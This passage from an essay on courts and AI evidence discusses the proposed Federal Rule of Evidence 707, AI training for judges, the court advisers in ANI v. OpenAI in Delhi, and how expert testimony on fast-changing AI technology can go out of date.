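Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Critics also worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose suggestions seem to have influenced the draft, answered that "the status quo already allows this"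 (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward and prepared a narrower draft that covers only AI. The new draft would require a party to warn its opponent before using AI evidence and, ordinarily, to have an expert explain how the system produced the result reliably. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needs the rule at all, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

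Draft Rule 707 would make some judges hear an expert before they trusted an AI system's output, but it would do little about mistaken beliefs that enter a ruling through a brief or a judge's own assumptions. The rule concerns evidence at trial, and judges don't have to follow most evidence rules when they decide a preliminary question, such as whether a privilege exists, so it would not have kept Claude's answer about legal advice out of *Heppner*. It also would not apply to a judge who asks a chatbot what "landscaping" means.

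### Manuals, courses and what they change

Justice Kagan wrote the foreword to the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center sends to federal judges. Baker and Hobart, who both teach law, wrote the manual's guide to AI, and Baker is a former appeals judge. Their legal backgrounds probably make the guide easier for judges to use, though a computer scientist might have explained different things.

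Other training materials for judges include *Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness, and Litigation* (Cwik, Grimm and colleagues, 2022), published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The paper, co-written by the federal judge Paul Grimm, noted that few decisions had directly addressed whether AI evidence is admissible.

There is no good evidence yet on whether any of this improves rulings about AI. The closest evidence is a 2011 study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, which found that parties in simpler antitrust cases were less likely to appeal decisions by judges with basic training in economics. The training made no clear difference in cases that required complicated economic evidence. An introductory course on AI might likewise prevent elementary mistakes, such as confusing a chatbot with a search engine, without preparing a judge to evaluate a dispute about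 memorization.

Training can change judges' opinions as well as their knowledge. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied an economics program, funded by businesses and foundations, that a large share of federal judges attended between the 1970s and 1990s. Afterwards, the judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. A course on AI funded by the industry or its critics might have a similar effect, and lawyers in a later case could not cross-examine the teacher.

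### Two advisers in Delhi

An Indian lawsuit is the most direct test so far of court-appointed advisers in a generative AI case. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 for using its material to train ChatGPT and to answer users' questions. Justice Amit Bansal appointed two advisers at the start because recent technology had raised a range of issues, according to Naik Naik's *Delhi HC Seeks Assistance Of Experts In ANI’s Lawsuit Alleging Copyright Infringement* (2024). Indian law calls them *amici curiae*, but unlike most American amici, they advise at the court's request.

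Both advisers were lawyers. According to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, Adarsh Ramanujan practices intellectual property law and Arul George Scaria teaches it. They could tell the judge what Indian copyright law requires, but an engineer could have better explained what a model stores. If the two sides describe the technology differently, the judge still has no neutral technical expert to ask.

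The advisers also disagreed with each other. *ANI vs OpenAI Legal Battle* (Parasnis, 2025) reports that Ramanujan told the court in March 2025 that storing copyrighted material is itself infringement. Scaria took a view more favorable to OpenAI. Their disagreement was useful in one respect, because a judge who had appointed only one of them might have mistaken a contested opinion for settled law. By mid-August 2026, both had finished their closing arguments and the Delhi High Court had reserved judgment.

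### Experts who disagree or have a stake

A judge who wants a neutral expert on AI needs someone who understands the most advanced models but doesn't depend on a company that makes them. This requirement rules out many of the best-informed people, including outside researchers who use the developers' money or computing power, as it does in the suits to halt AI development. Independence was also disputed in the breast implant litigation, where the plaintiffs objected that one member of the expert panel had financial dealings with a manufacturer. Judge Pointer found no sign of bias and kept the panel's report.

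Experts can also have trouble getting access to what they need. Davis could compare ADAPTER with OSCAR because both companies had turned over their code. An expert may need a model's weights, its training data and a lot of computing power to find out what it memorized, or the developer's internal test results to find out how an AI agent behaves. A court can order a company to provide these to an appointed expert in confidence. Without an order, an independent expert may have to rely on what the developer has chosen to publish.

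Judges can manage disagreement between experts more easily when they know what it is about. Courts in Australia, and some in England, have experts from both sides testify together. The experts first write a joint statement of what they agree on, then discuss the rest in front of the judge and question each other. In a case about a language model, the experts might agree on how many passages a test extracted but disagree about whether ordinary users would see them. The count can correct a false belief, but the judge has to decide the question about users because it depends partly on what the law counts as ordinary use.

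This method helps less with forecasts. If Stuart Russell had discussed the risk of AI catastrophe with an equally distinguished sceptic in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the jury would have learned why they disagreed but not who was right.

### Facts that go out of date

Expert knowledge takes time to reach a judge. The breast implant panel worked for about two years, but the delay did little harm because silicone and the immune system did not change in the meantime. The National Academies' *Emerging Areas of Science, Engineering, and Medicine for the Courts* (2021) describes a February 2021 workshop on topics for the new *Reference Manual*. ChatGPT appeared after the workshop but before the edition came out in 2025.

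Some headings in the earlier primer by Baker and colleagues are now more outdated than others. "Accuracy depends on the quality and volume of data" is still broadly true. "Humans are always involved" is true in the sense that people design AI systems, but a judge could take it to mean that a person approves each action, which is false of many AI agents. "Narrow AI is brittle" was sound advice about programs built for one task, but it has little bearing on models that can do thousands.

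Precedent makes this worse, because a judge may copy a description of a technology from an earlier ruling long after the description has stopped being true, as could happen with the findings in *Reno*. An expert can reduce this risk by stating the model and version tested, the date, and what kind of change would alter the conclusion. A judge can include those details in the opinion and, if an order is still in force, let the parties return with new evidence.

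In *Altai*, Walker called *Whelan*'s understanding of computer science "somewhat outdated" after only six years. He warned that his own procedure might not suit later technology either, and said trial judges could modify it if so. But his test has lasted for more than three decades in several courts, because it contains few claims about how programs work. A judge applying it has to find out what efficiency and outside circumstances required of a particular program, and an expert can answer that question for each new program.
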